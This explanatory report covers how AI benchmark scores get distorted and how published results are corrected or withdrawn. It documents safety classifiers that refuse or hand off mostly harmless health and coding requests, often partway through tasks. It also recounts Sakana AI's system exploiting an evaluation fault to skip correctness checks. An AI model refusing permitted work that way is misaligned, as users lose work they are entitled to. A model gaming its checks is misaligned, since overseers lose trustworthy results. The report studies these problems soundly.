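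Fable 5 handed over 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%, 95% interval 44.2% to 53.0%) to Opus 4.8. It handed over 88.9% of questions about cancer, 79.3% of those about reproductive health, 68.0% of those about infectious disease, 63.1% of those about a patient's outlook, and none about treatment. It also handed over 95% of questions containing the word "survive". The questions were mostly harmless, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the comparison model, answered 218 of the 243.

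The 48.6% may not apply to health questions in general. Adiniaev and colleagues took the first 500 questions of their source in alphabetical order, which favours certain opening words, and wording strongly affected the classifiers. They also measured which model answered, not how good the answers were. But the topics differed so much that a medical score based only on the questions Fable 5 answered itself would cover few questions about cancer and many about treatment. Adiniaev and colleagues recommend that audits of medical AI report fallback rates alongside the quality of answers.

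Because of this selection, a fair comparison has to use the same tasks for every model. Suppose a rival solved 35% of all 262 SRE Bench tasks. This would be lower than Fable 5.1's 41.8%, but the rival might have solved 60% of the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 completed. If the rival has classifiers too, the evaluator should compare the models only on tasks that both completed. As with the invented models A and B, the result then applies only to those tasks. It is also less precise, with a standard error of 6 points for 28 successes in 67 tasks, compared with 2.6 points for the service score on all 262.

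The fallback models solved 32 (16%) of the 195 SRE Bench tasks on which they assisted. This could mean that they were weaker than Fable 5.1, or that the classifiers had diverted harder tasks. Running the fallback models alone on all 262 tasks would help tell which explanation is right.

Long tasks add another kind of selection, because a classifier can intervene after the model has started. LatchBio, which builds tests of biological data analysis, found that on several of its benchmarks most of Fable 5.1's refusals came partway through. In the typical case, LatchBio reports, the model had already run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. If a classifier has a chance f of stopping the model at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of completing m steps is

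P = (1 − f)^m

With f = 1%, the model completes 90% of ten-step tasks on its own but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. The self-answered subset would therefore contain mostly short tasks, which are often easier. The subset also depends on what the model does during each task, so a second run of the same test could produce a different subset.

When another model finishes a task that the tested model started, the result can't be credited to either model alone. The safest approach is to keep such tasks out of the group that the tested model answered itself, as Agents' Last Exam did, and to report how many there were.

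Sometimes the tested model answers none of the tasks itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% on ProgramBench, a programming test, but that Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks. The first formula is then undefined for Fable 5, because it divides zero by zero. The Mythos 5 score is a good measure of what the weights shared by both models can do, but not of what a Fable 5 customer would receive.

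### Checking two published results

BridgeBench, a set of programming tests, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9. This looks like a model that has lost most of its ability to find faults in code. But only 3 of the 12 debugging tasks had reached the model. If all tasks carry equal weight and blocked ones score zero, even perfect answers to the other three give

3/12 × 100 = 25

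The reported 25.9 is slightly above this limit, so the scoring must have differed a little, perhaps through unequal weights or some credit for a blocked task. A score this close to the limit suggests that Fable 5 did very well on the three tasks it received. The drop in score reflects what a customer with no fallback would experience, since nine of the twelve debugging requests produced nothing useful. It is not evidence that the model got worse at debugging, and three tasks would be too few to show that.

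The figures for Agents' Last Exam are harder to reconcile. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% on untouched tasks, 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall, and puts the share of tasks that Fable 5 refused at about 35%. The overall rate should be the weighted average of the other two:

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

This is a point too low. Working backwards from the three pass rates gives a diverted share of

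d = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) = 0.15

Rounding could move this only to between 13% and 17%, so at least one of the four figures must come from a different calculation.

The number of tasks helps to identify which one. Sun and colleagues tested 152 public tasks. If the evaluators split all 152 into two groups and counted whole passes, only one split reproduces both rates: 23 passes in 101 untouched tasks (22.8%) and 9 in 51 diverted tasks (17.6%). That split makes the diverted share 34%, close to the reported 35%. The rates for two other models also fit 101 tasks, with 24 passes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (23.8%) and 16 for Opus 4.8 (15.8%).

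The overall 22.0% is therefore probably the figure that doesn't fit. The two groups together have 32 passes in 152 tasks, or 21.1%, whereas 22.0% corresponds to 33.5 passes. The half pass suggests an average over repeated runs, and Sun and colleagues did run some configurations more than once. The split between the two groups may come from a single run. This is a reconstruction from rounded numbers, but it would explain the discrepancy without a grading error.

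The discrepancy does not affect the ranking. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of all tasks, ahead of Fable 5 by either calculation. But on the untouched tasks the two models were only one pass apart, which is too little to show that either was better. If the reconstruction is right, GPT-5.5 also passed about a quarter of the 51 diverted tasks, so these were not unusually hard for it. Opus 4.8 alone passed 8 of the diverted tasks and the combination of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 passed 9, so most of Fable 5's advantage over its predecessor disappeared where the classifiers intervened.

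These are historical results. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists a newer version with 122 tasks, on which the best model passes 45.9%.

### A rule for reporting, and its limits

Evaluators can avoid most of these puzzles by publishing four counts for each benchmark: how many tasks the requested model completed itself, how many of those it solved, how many tasks were blocked or involved another model, and how many of those ended in a correct answer. Anyone can calculate all three quantities from these counts. The headline should name the quantity it uses and any fallback model. For SRE Bench, it could read: "Fable 5.1 with Opus fallback solved 22.9% of tasks; Fable completed 67 of the 262 tasks itself and solved 28 of those."

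Evaluators should also name the main quantity in their pre-registered plan. Buyers need the service score if they will use fallback, and the score that counts blocked tasks as zero if they won't. A researcher comparing abilities needs the self-answered score, with rivals scored on the same tasks. If the ranking of two models depends on which quantity is used, evaluators should not simply state in the headline that one outperforms the other.

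Some evaluators already follow part of this rule. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* includes "Default Fallback" in the model's label, so the information stays with the score when somebody copies it into another table. But the label does not show how much the fallback contributed, which varies widely between tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallback on 2% of Fable 5's tasks on GDPval-AA, a test of office work, and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam.

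The diverted share also needs a consistent unit. Anthropic said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, while Artificial Analysis counted it in about 8% of tasks in June. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens. These numbers don't show whether fallback became rarer, because diverted questions can make up a large share of tasks but a small share of tokens if they are short. Counting tasks is most useful because the scores are also calculated by task.

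A serious objection to any such score is that the developer can change the classifiers after the test, as Anthropic did within weeks. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, when the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on July 1 with a new classifier and warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

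Mercor, a company that tests AI on professional work, measured the difference on its software benchmark, APEX-SWE. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. Its *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% after the model's return. The benchmark has two equally weighted halves. Integration, in which models build connections between systems, fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Observability, in which they diagnose faults from records of running software, fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, which accounts for 9.7 of the 10.7 points lost overall. The score on a separate test of work in law, banking and consulting barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

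Mercor attributes the loss to the new classifier, which is supported by the loss occurring in the kind of work that Anthropic had warned about. But Mercor does not report how many tasks the classifier diverted in either month, so readers cannot calculate how well Fable 5 did on the tasks it completed. With the four counts, they could have checked whether its score on those tasks had stayed the same.

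Classifiers can also become less strict. Anthropic says it started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and planned to refine it later. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that when Claude Opus 5 came out in July, its cybersecurity safeguards handed over requests less often than Fable 5's. A low service score from June may therefore understate the performance customers got in the autumn, just as a high score from early June overstated what programmers got in July.

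Classifier changes limit how long a service score stays current, but they are not a reason to leave out the fallback. The self-answered score has the same problem, since a new classifier also changes which tasks are in the subset. Evaluators can give the test dates beside the score and record which model answered each task. After a classifier changes, they can resend the short questions and regrade only those that now go to a different model. For long tasks they have to repeat the whole run, because the classifier may trigger at any point.

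## Correcting, withdrawing and superseding a published result

When evaluators find that a second model answered part of a published test, they must decide what to tell people who have already read the headline. Sometimes a figure changes but the claim still holds. In other cases, no evidence for the claim remains, or the new figures support the opposite conclusion.

### Which notice a claim needs

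A correction is not always enough. In a withdrawal, the authors announce that they no longer assert the result. In a retraction, a journal or other publisher tells readers that they cannot rely on a paper's findings. Editors who have serious doubts but too little evidence to decide can publish an expression of concern. A superseded result was sound when published, but newer or better evidence has since replaced it.

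The choice depends mainly on what remains of the main claim once the error is repaired. For a comparison between two models, the corrected confidence interval provides a simple test. Suppose evaluators claimed that A outperforms B, and the corrected 95% interval for A's lead runs from L to U:

L > 0: the claim survives

L ≤ 0 ≤ U: the data no longer support the claim

U < 0: the data contradict the claim

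| State of the main claim | Suitable notice | What readers can now believe |
|---|---|---|
| Survives, with some details wrong | Correction | The claim, with the new figures |
| In doubt while somebody investigates | Expression of concern | Nothing firm yet |
| Unsupported | Withdrawal or retraction | Neither the claim nor its opposite |
| Contradicted | Withdrawal or retraction, with the new finding | The opposite, as far as the new data support it |
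| Sound when published, now out of date | Notice of the newer result | The old claim, for the old conditions |

METR's change to its curve-fitting warranted a correction because it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models, but those models could still do long tasks. The retracted paper by Protzko and colleagues fits the table less well, because its false statement about pre-registration did not by itself make its replication rates wrong. A journal can therefore retract a paper because of how researchers reached a finding, even though the finding may still be right.

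### What journals and archives keep visible

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors on these decisions. Its *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe retraction as a way to correct the literature, not to punish authors, and apply it to honest mistakes as well as misconduct. The previous edition, *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), advised against retraction when the main findings were still reliable and a correction could address the error.

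The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets more detailed rules for medical journals. Under its *Corrections and Version Control*, a journal publishes a notice that lists the changes and cites the original, and posts a new version with the dates of the changes. It also archives every earlier version, either publicly or on request, and marks the old electronic versions to show that a newer one exists. ICMJE limits corrections to errors of fact that the authors should have recognised at the time, and excludes "matters of debate and evolving science and methods".

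A paper with many wrong figures may need only a correction, not a retraction. *Retraction and republication* (Cagney, Horton and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of hospital care in which a miscalculation had affected almost every numerical result. The share of patients who received aspirin within 24 hours of admission in 2001, for example, changed from 79.3% to 79.7%. Two clinical and two statistical reviewers checked the new figures and agreed that the conclusions stood. *The Lancet* retracted the study and republished a corrected version. Under ICMJE's present rules, a correction would be enough, because the direction and implications of the results did not change.

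ICMJE now reserves retraction with republication for honest errors that change the conclusions, provided the underlying science appears valid and the new version passes another review. Editors also called this "replacement" until ICMJE dropped the term in January 2026. In *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations*, Enago welcomes the change because it makes clear that the original paper had to be retracted.

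Readers also have to be able to find the notice. In *Corrections, retractions and removals for journals*, Cambridge University Press promises that all such notices are free to read and that the notice and the article link to each other. In 2024 NISO, which sets standards for American publishers and libraries, issued a recommended practice on retractions and expressions of concern. NISO asks publishers to put "RETRACTED" in front of the paper's title, to publish the notice as a separate item with its own identifier, and to pass the new status on to databases. It leaves others to decide whether to retract a paper.

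AI researchers publish much of their work on arXiv, a website that doesn't require peer review. Authors cannot delete a paper once arXiv has announced it, but they can post a corrected version or a withdrawal with a stated reason. The earlier versions remain available. The ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, distinguishes an erratum (a separate list of errors) from a revision (a new version of the paper with a short explanation). It keeps the old version of a revised paper, and it leaves a retracted paper in the archive with a visible mark.

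These rules do not apply to company blogs, leaderboards or social media accounts, where many headline claims first appear. In October 2025, OpenAI manager Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. The Decoder reports that OpenAI researchers quickly walked the claim back after criticism and that Weil's post has since been deleted. Anyone who follows an old link to the post now finds neither the claim nor an explanation. When COPE advised a journal on a different case, its central question was whether readers know they are not reading the article as first published.

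Journals have had more trouble acting quickly. COPE asks editors to publish a retraction as soon as they are confident a paper is seriously flawed, and an expression of concern if the investigation will take several months. In Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, Andrew Grey, who has exposed many unreliable papers, calls this too vague and says a notice should follow within a few weeks of the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replies that investigations vary too much for a fixed deadline. Grey's objection is stronger for AI evaluations. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were released only about three months apart, so an investigation of ordinary academic length could end after most of the decisions that a wrong score might influence had already been made.

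### OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them on October 7 because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI records such changes in a public log beside the manuscripts, and each withdrawn paper includes an explanation of the error.

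Withdrawing a proof does not refute the proposition. If a pupil makes two mistakes while proving that the sum of two odd numbers is even, the proof fails, but the sum is still even. One of the withdrawn manuscripts concerned Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, a special case of the Hodge conjecture in geometry. The withdrawal returned that case to its status before the release. It may be true, but this manuscript does not prove it.

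OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial news site, the revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an outdated citation. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the same number and call repairs on this scale normal in frontier mathematics. But readers who have already used one of these results need to know which kind of change was made, because a repaired proof leaves the theorem as it was, while a corrected statement changes the theorem itself.

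The withdrawals and revisions together affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. This counts only the errors found within a few days, so the true error rate could be higher. The Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend, quoted by 金融界, expected more errors to turn up. They should be concentrated in the results without a computer-checked proof, since the proof checker Lean would reject an argument broken by a sign error. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had warned readers, in a passage quoted by *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

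The other 705 manuscripts have no entry in the log of changes, and readers cannot tell which of them specialists have checked and found sound and which nobody has read. OpenAI also released the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders usually cannot trace an error to its origin or look for others with the same cause. A more useful log would also record who found each error, who has checked each manuscript, and whether the total of 372 still holds.

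The two dependent papers show that one error can spread. The release's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, a problem about equations with fractional solutions, relies on two other new results from the same release. AI evaluations have similar dependencies. A composite index includes the scores of its component benchmarks, and a company may quote a rival's published score in its own comparison. A notice about a wrong score should therefore name the indexes, charts and comparisons that use it, as far as the evaluators know them.

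### Other claims that outsiders overturned

In June 2023, a paper led by MIT researchers, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, solved every question in a test set from the university's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses. In *No, GPT4 can't ace MIT* (2023), three MIT students, Raunak Chowdhuri, Neil Deshmukh and David Koplow, showed that about 4% of the questions could not be solved from the information given, so a perfect score was evidence of a fault. They also found that some prompts contained worked examples nearly identical to the test question. GPT-4 graded its own answers against the official solutions, and the procedure tried another prompt whenever an answer was marked wrong, so the answer key helped GPT-4 reach the right answer.

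The claim of a perfect score was therefore false, not just unsupported. But the withdrawal comment on arXiv gives a different reason, that the authors had not received permission to release the data. A reader who sees only the comment could conclude that the result was sound.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system could write code for Nvidia chips that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common versions. Within about a day, users who ran the code found that one program with a claimed 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the original. Sakana AI then reported that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some programs avoid the check for correct output. Because the company named the fault, other teams could look for it in their own harnesses. The company also apologised, said it was revising the paper, and tightened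 its tests. Several of its researchers published a stricter benchmark for such code that September.

Outsiders can learn much less when the problem lies in data they cannot see. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they had an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy. MIT also said that it had told the author to ask arXiv to withdraw the paper and that, because he had not done so, it was asking arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Author-led withdrawal works only if the author cooperates. The case leaves no evidence either way about the tool's effect on discovery, because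 there is no reliable dataset to re-analyse.

Retracting a meta-analysis does not retract the studies it pooled. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis of 51 studies in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in 2025, reporting that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' learning performance. The journal retracted the paper in 2026. Readers can no longer rely on the pooled estimate, but the retraction did not show that ChatGPT fails to help students, and it did not discredit each of the 51 studies. Errors in the pooled studies can also undermine a meta-analysis. According to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, COPE's grounds for retraction include a meta-analysis whose conclusions rely on papers that have been corrected or retracted.

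### METR's slowdown result

METR's best-known study of programmers shows why "superseded" needs its own category. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Many people shortened this to "AI slows programmers down", although METR's title specified "early-2025 AI" and experienced open-source developers.

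METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and described the results in February 2026. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own demonstrates a speedup.

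METR also explained that it distrusted these figures because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, the experiment understated AI's benefit. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data weak evidence of the size of the increase. It announced that it was changing the experiment's design.

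None of this makes the 2025 result an error, so a correction or withdrawal would be misleading. ICMJE's exclusion of evolving science applies. The 19% remains METR's estimate for those developers using the tools of early 2025, but it is out of date for current tools. The best notice on the old page would give the dates of the experiment, link to the 2026 results and warn that they do not provide a precise replacement. Simply replacing "19% slower" with "18% faster" would repeat the original mistake, and the newer number is less reliable.

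### Withdrawn claims in circulation

A retraction notice often fails to reach the people who use the retracted claim. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports a similar pattern across retracted papers in general. In a random sample of 397, 212 papers (53%) received citations at least a year after retraction. The median for those 212 was one such citation, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 total. Gracia did not compare the retracted papers with similar unretracted ones, so the figures do not show how much a retraction reduces citation.

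The study mainly examined the text that language models learn from. Gracia searched peS2o, a public training dataset of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found about 12,200 of them, nearly a third. In a checked sample, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the dataset. Corrections to European Union law were missing even more often from a legal training dataset, where 1,989 of 2,082 testable errors (95.5%) remained uncorrected. For example, the dataset's French text of one directive on working time requires employers to keep records for at least one year, whereas the corrected text requires two.

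Gracia then wrote 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected legal texts, and asked five language models to answer them without any documents. In 57% of the responses, the models gave neither version. When they gave one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time (interval 31% to 60%), so they did about as well as chance.

The next test is the most useful for anyone writing a correction. Gracia showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected text 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and the words "original text" or "corrigendum", the models chose correctly 93% of the time, and the four larger ones at least 99% of the time. This was an easy test, since the label practically gives the answer. The labels were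 also in the prompt, and Gracia did not test whether labels in training data would help.

The study has several weaknesses. A single AI model, Claude, did all the reading and classification, and a law student checked only some examples. Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measurement instrument. A legal language model trained on a collection that includes the faulty legal dataset did not prefer the erroneous passages more than its base model did, so the study does not establish that the models' wrong answers came from these datasets. Gracia registered every step by putting a hash of the plan in the Bitcoin blockchain, which records the date. But for three steps the date is 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, and the only evidence that the plan came first is Gracia's own logs. The paper discloses these late dates, along with six failed quality checks and several predictions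 that turned out wrong.

The results still suggest an easy precaution, which is to put a dated status label beside the claim itself. When somebody copies the original text into a dataset, a slide or another leaderboard, the label is more likely than a correction on a separate page to be copied with it.

### A notice for models A and B

The evaluators of the invented models A and B have to write such a label. They claimed a 7-point lead for A, then learned that a fallback model had answered 200 of A's 1,000 tasks. As soon as somebody noticed a second model's name in the logs, they could have published an expression of concern: "We are checking whether another model answered some of model A's tasks. Please do not rely on the comparison until we report back."

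They can now do the paired analysis that needs task-by-task results. Suppose that on the 800 tasks A answered itself, A alone solved 130 and B alone solved 110. For n tasks, with a solved only by A and b solved only by B, A's lead and its standard error are

lead = (a − b)/n

SE = √( a + b − (a − b)²/n ) / n

A leads by 20/800, or 2.5 points, with a standard error of √(240 − 0.5)/800, or 1.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 1.3 points in B's favour to 6.3 in A's. By the test above, the data no longer support the claim.

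If the evaluators count the blocked tasks as failures for A, B leads by 7 points, with an interval of 3.5 to 10.5 points, and the data contradict the claim that a customer gets more from A without fallback. The notice has to state which claim it withdraws. If the evaluators' plan counted refusals as unsolved but had no rule for answers that came from another model without disclosure, both new analyses are exploratory.

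| Entry | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Status label | WITHDRAWN, November 23, 2026 |
| Old claim | "Model A outperforms model B by 7 percentage points", published November 12, 2026 |
| Status of the claim | We no longer assert that A outperforms B. Our data do not settle which model is more able. |
| Error | A safety filter blocked A on 200 of 1,000 tasks, and another model answered them. We counted those answers as A's. |
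| How it was found | A reader compared the model names in our public logs with the report on November 16. We thank her, with her permission. |
| New analysis | On the 800 tasks A answered, A leads by 2.5 points (95% interval −1.3 to 6.3). With blocked tasks counted as failures, B leads by 7.0 points (3.5 to 10.5). We chose both analyses after seeing the results. |
| Affected items | The announcement, the abstract, the results chart and A's row on our leaderboard |
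| Not affected | B's score and the grading of individual answers |
| Records | Links to the original report, the corrected report, the logs and the analysis code |

The notice names the reader who raised the concern only with their permission, as COPE recommends for third parties. It repeats the old claim word for word so that people who search for the claim will find the withdrawal. The label comes before the quotation because some readers will see only the first two lines.

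The evaluators should put the label at the top of the original page, keep the old text readable below it, and post the notice wherever they announced the result. They should also write to anyone they know has reused the score. If the benchmark itself had been at fault, other models' scores would have needed attention too. If a new test later shows A ahead, the evaluators can publish that as a new result with its own date and a link to the withdrawn one. They should not reinstate the old claim, because the November data would still not support it.

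## Version numbers for benchmarks and scores

If the evaluators of models A and B run a new test after withdrawing their claim, it will probably differ from the old one. Somebody may have repaired a few tasks, updated the harness or changed how the grader treats rounding. The old and new scores would share a benchmark name but come from different tests, so the gap between them would not show how much the models differ.

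### Four labels for one score

A score needs four version labels. The model label gives the exact version and settings, which evaluators can take from their identity record. The benchmark label identifies the tasks as the model receives them. The harness label covers the software, tools, standing prompt, and limits on time and tokens. The scoring-rule label covers everything that turns stored answers into a published figure, including the answer key, the grader, the exclusions and any statistical model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong) describes a grader that rejects "4.00" because the answer key lists "4". Fixing that grader changes the score even though the model's answer stays the same.

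FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, has gone through several such changes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records those made to Tier 4, the hardest group of problems. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models kept running out, and reran a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026, it found a grader fault in one problem and regraded the stored answers. Another problem was misstated, so the models had answered the wrong question and Epoch AI had to rerun it, which it did only for models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

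| Label | Example of a change | What evaluators have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A developer releases a new version | Run the new version on every task |
| Benchmark | Somebody corrects a problem statement | Rerun that problem for every model |
| Harness | The token limit rises | Rerun everything |
| Scoring rule | Somebody corrects a key or a grader | Regrade the stored answers |

Small changes to a benchmark can affect a ranking. Tier 4 had 48 scored problems at the time, so each was worth 2.1 percentage points. After the January repairs, GPT-5.2 at "high" effort gained credit for both problems, the same model at "xhigh" effort gained credit for one, and most other models gained none.

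### Dividing a change among its causes

Suppose evaluators publish a score of 50% for model A in March and 70% for its successor, A2, in September, but change the tasks, harness and scoring rule in between. To find out how much of the 20-point rise comes from the model, they start with the March test and change one element at a time.

| Measurement | Model | Tasks | Harness | Scoring rule | Score | Change |
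|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in March | A | old | old | old | 50% | |
| Regrade A's stored answers | A | old | old | new | 54% | +4 |
| Run A on the corrected tasks | A | new | old | new | 60% | +6 |
| Run A in the new harness | A | new | new | new | 63% | +3 |
| Published in September | A2 | new | new | new | 70% | +7 |

Only 7 of the 20 points come from replacing A with A2. A headline about the new model should use that 7-point difference, because nothing but the model changed in that comparison.

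The size of each step can depend on the order of the changes. If A2's advantage lies mostly in tasks that were broken in March, it might beat A by only 3 points in the old test. When two elements change, such as tasks and harness, evaluators can measure all four combinations and average the two possible orders. Let s(T, H) be the score with task set T and harness H, where 0 means old and 1 means new. Then

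task effect = ½ × { [s(1,0) − s(0,0)] + [s(1,1) − s(0,1)] }

harness effect = ½ × { [s(0,1) − s(0,0)] + [s(1,1) − s(1,0)] }

The two effects always add up to the whole change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives real figures for this calculation. METR revised its tasks and moved from Vivaria, its own harness platform, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 for all four combinations of old and new tasks and platforms.

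| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The horizon rose by 25 minutes in total. The new tasks added 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect, an average of 31.5. Moving to Inspect subtracted 16 minutes on the old tasks and added 3 on the new ones, an average loss of 6.5. All four estimates have wide confidence intervals, so this breakdown is rough. METR attributes most of the changes across its models to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

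Changing all four labels creates 16 combinations, but evaluators can cover them in four runs, one for each pairing of model and harness. Each run can include both the old and new tasks, and evaluators can grade its answers under both rules.

They should also repeat at least one run unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance. For *AusClinBench*, a test of Australian clinical rules, Epstein (2026) ran one model twice under identical conditions and got different results on 2.8% of the items. Results on individual items can vary more than the total score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in its web app and six in Epoch AI's harness, but only four problems in both.

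### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch AI at first greatly underestimated the number of errors in FrontierMath. Mathematicians who reviewed a random sample of the problems a second time for Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that corrected scores would follow a human review. This gave readers a month's warning that the published scores might be wrong.

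Version 2 of FrontierMath came out on June 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the easier Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, for a total of 147 of the original 350. Tier 4 now has 43 problems, two of them public, which leaves 41 for scoring.

The Tier 4 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly rose from 35% (17 of 48 problems) to 73% (30 of 41). Readers can use the counts on Epoch AI's page to test whether the changed problems alone could produce such a rise, under the assumptions most favourable to that explanation.

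| Step | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |
| Remove seven problems, none of which GPT-5.5 had solved | 17 of 41 | 41.5% |
| Correct twelve problems, all of which it had failed and now solves | 29 of 41 | 70.7% |
| Reported for version 2 | 30 of 41 | 73.2% |

The changed problems can account for all but one problem of the rise, so GPT-5.5 must have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had failed before. The real number is probably higher, because the table covers the case in which it solved every corrected problem but only 17 of the 29 unchanged ones. If it solved 73% of each group, it got about 21 of the unchanged problems right, at least four more than before.

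Luck or a different effort setting could explain a few extra solutions. Epoch AI's two pages list the same prompt and token limits, and the version 2 changelog lists only corrected and removed problems. Publishing GPT-5.5's old and new results on the 29 unchanged problems would show how much of the rise came from something other than those corrections and removals.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems on the revised tier (97.6%), including the only one that no AI had solved before. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, and compared the result with a best score of about 5% when the tier was launched in July 2025. AI has clearly become much better at these problems, but the 5% comes from version 1. If all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 scored on that version and caused correct answers to be marked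 wrong, even a perfect model could have scored only 60%.

### Wrong answer keys in MMLU

Faulty answer keys also affect much older and easier benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of them to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They looked for questions on which all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026).

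There were 69 such questions. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found the answer key wrong on 34 of them. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, judged the key wrong on 29 and left six unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases with a wrong key. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct choice, and experts chose a third answer for the other.

The 34 cases are the strongest evidence, since the experts had made their corrections before this study. But MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the study, and the models all gave answers that differed from the original key in only 34 of those cases (40%), so the method missed the other 51. If it finds the same share of wrong keys elsewhere, the 63 it found would imply about 160 in total, or 3% of the questions.

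Correcting the 63 keys would not change the ranking of these 12 models. They all gave the same answer to each disputed question, so each would gain 61 points out of 5,406, or 1.1 percentage points. Wrong keys distort comparisons only on questions where the models disagree, and a search for unanimous answers cannot find those keys.

### When models agree on a wrong answer

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, evaluators should check the facts before changing the key. Models learn from much of the same text and can share its mistakes. In *AusClinBench*, all 28 models disagreed with the key on a question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, and 25 gave the previous Australian rule. The key was right, so a majority vote would have replaced the current rule with an outdated one.

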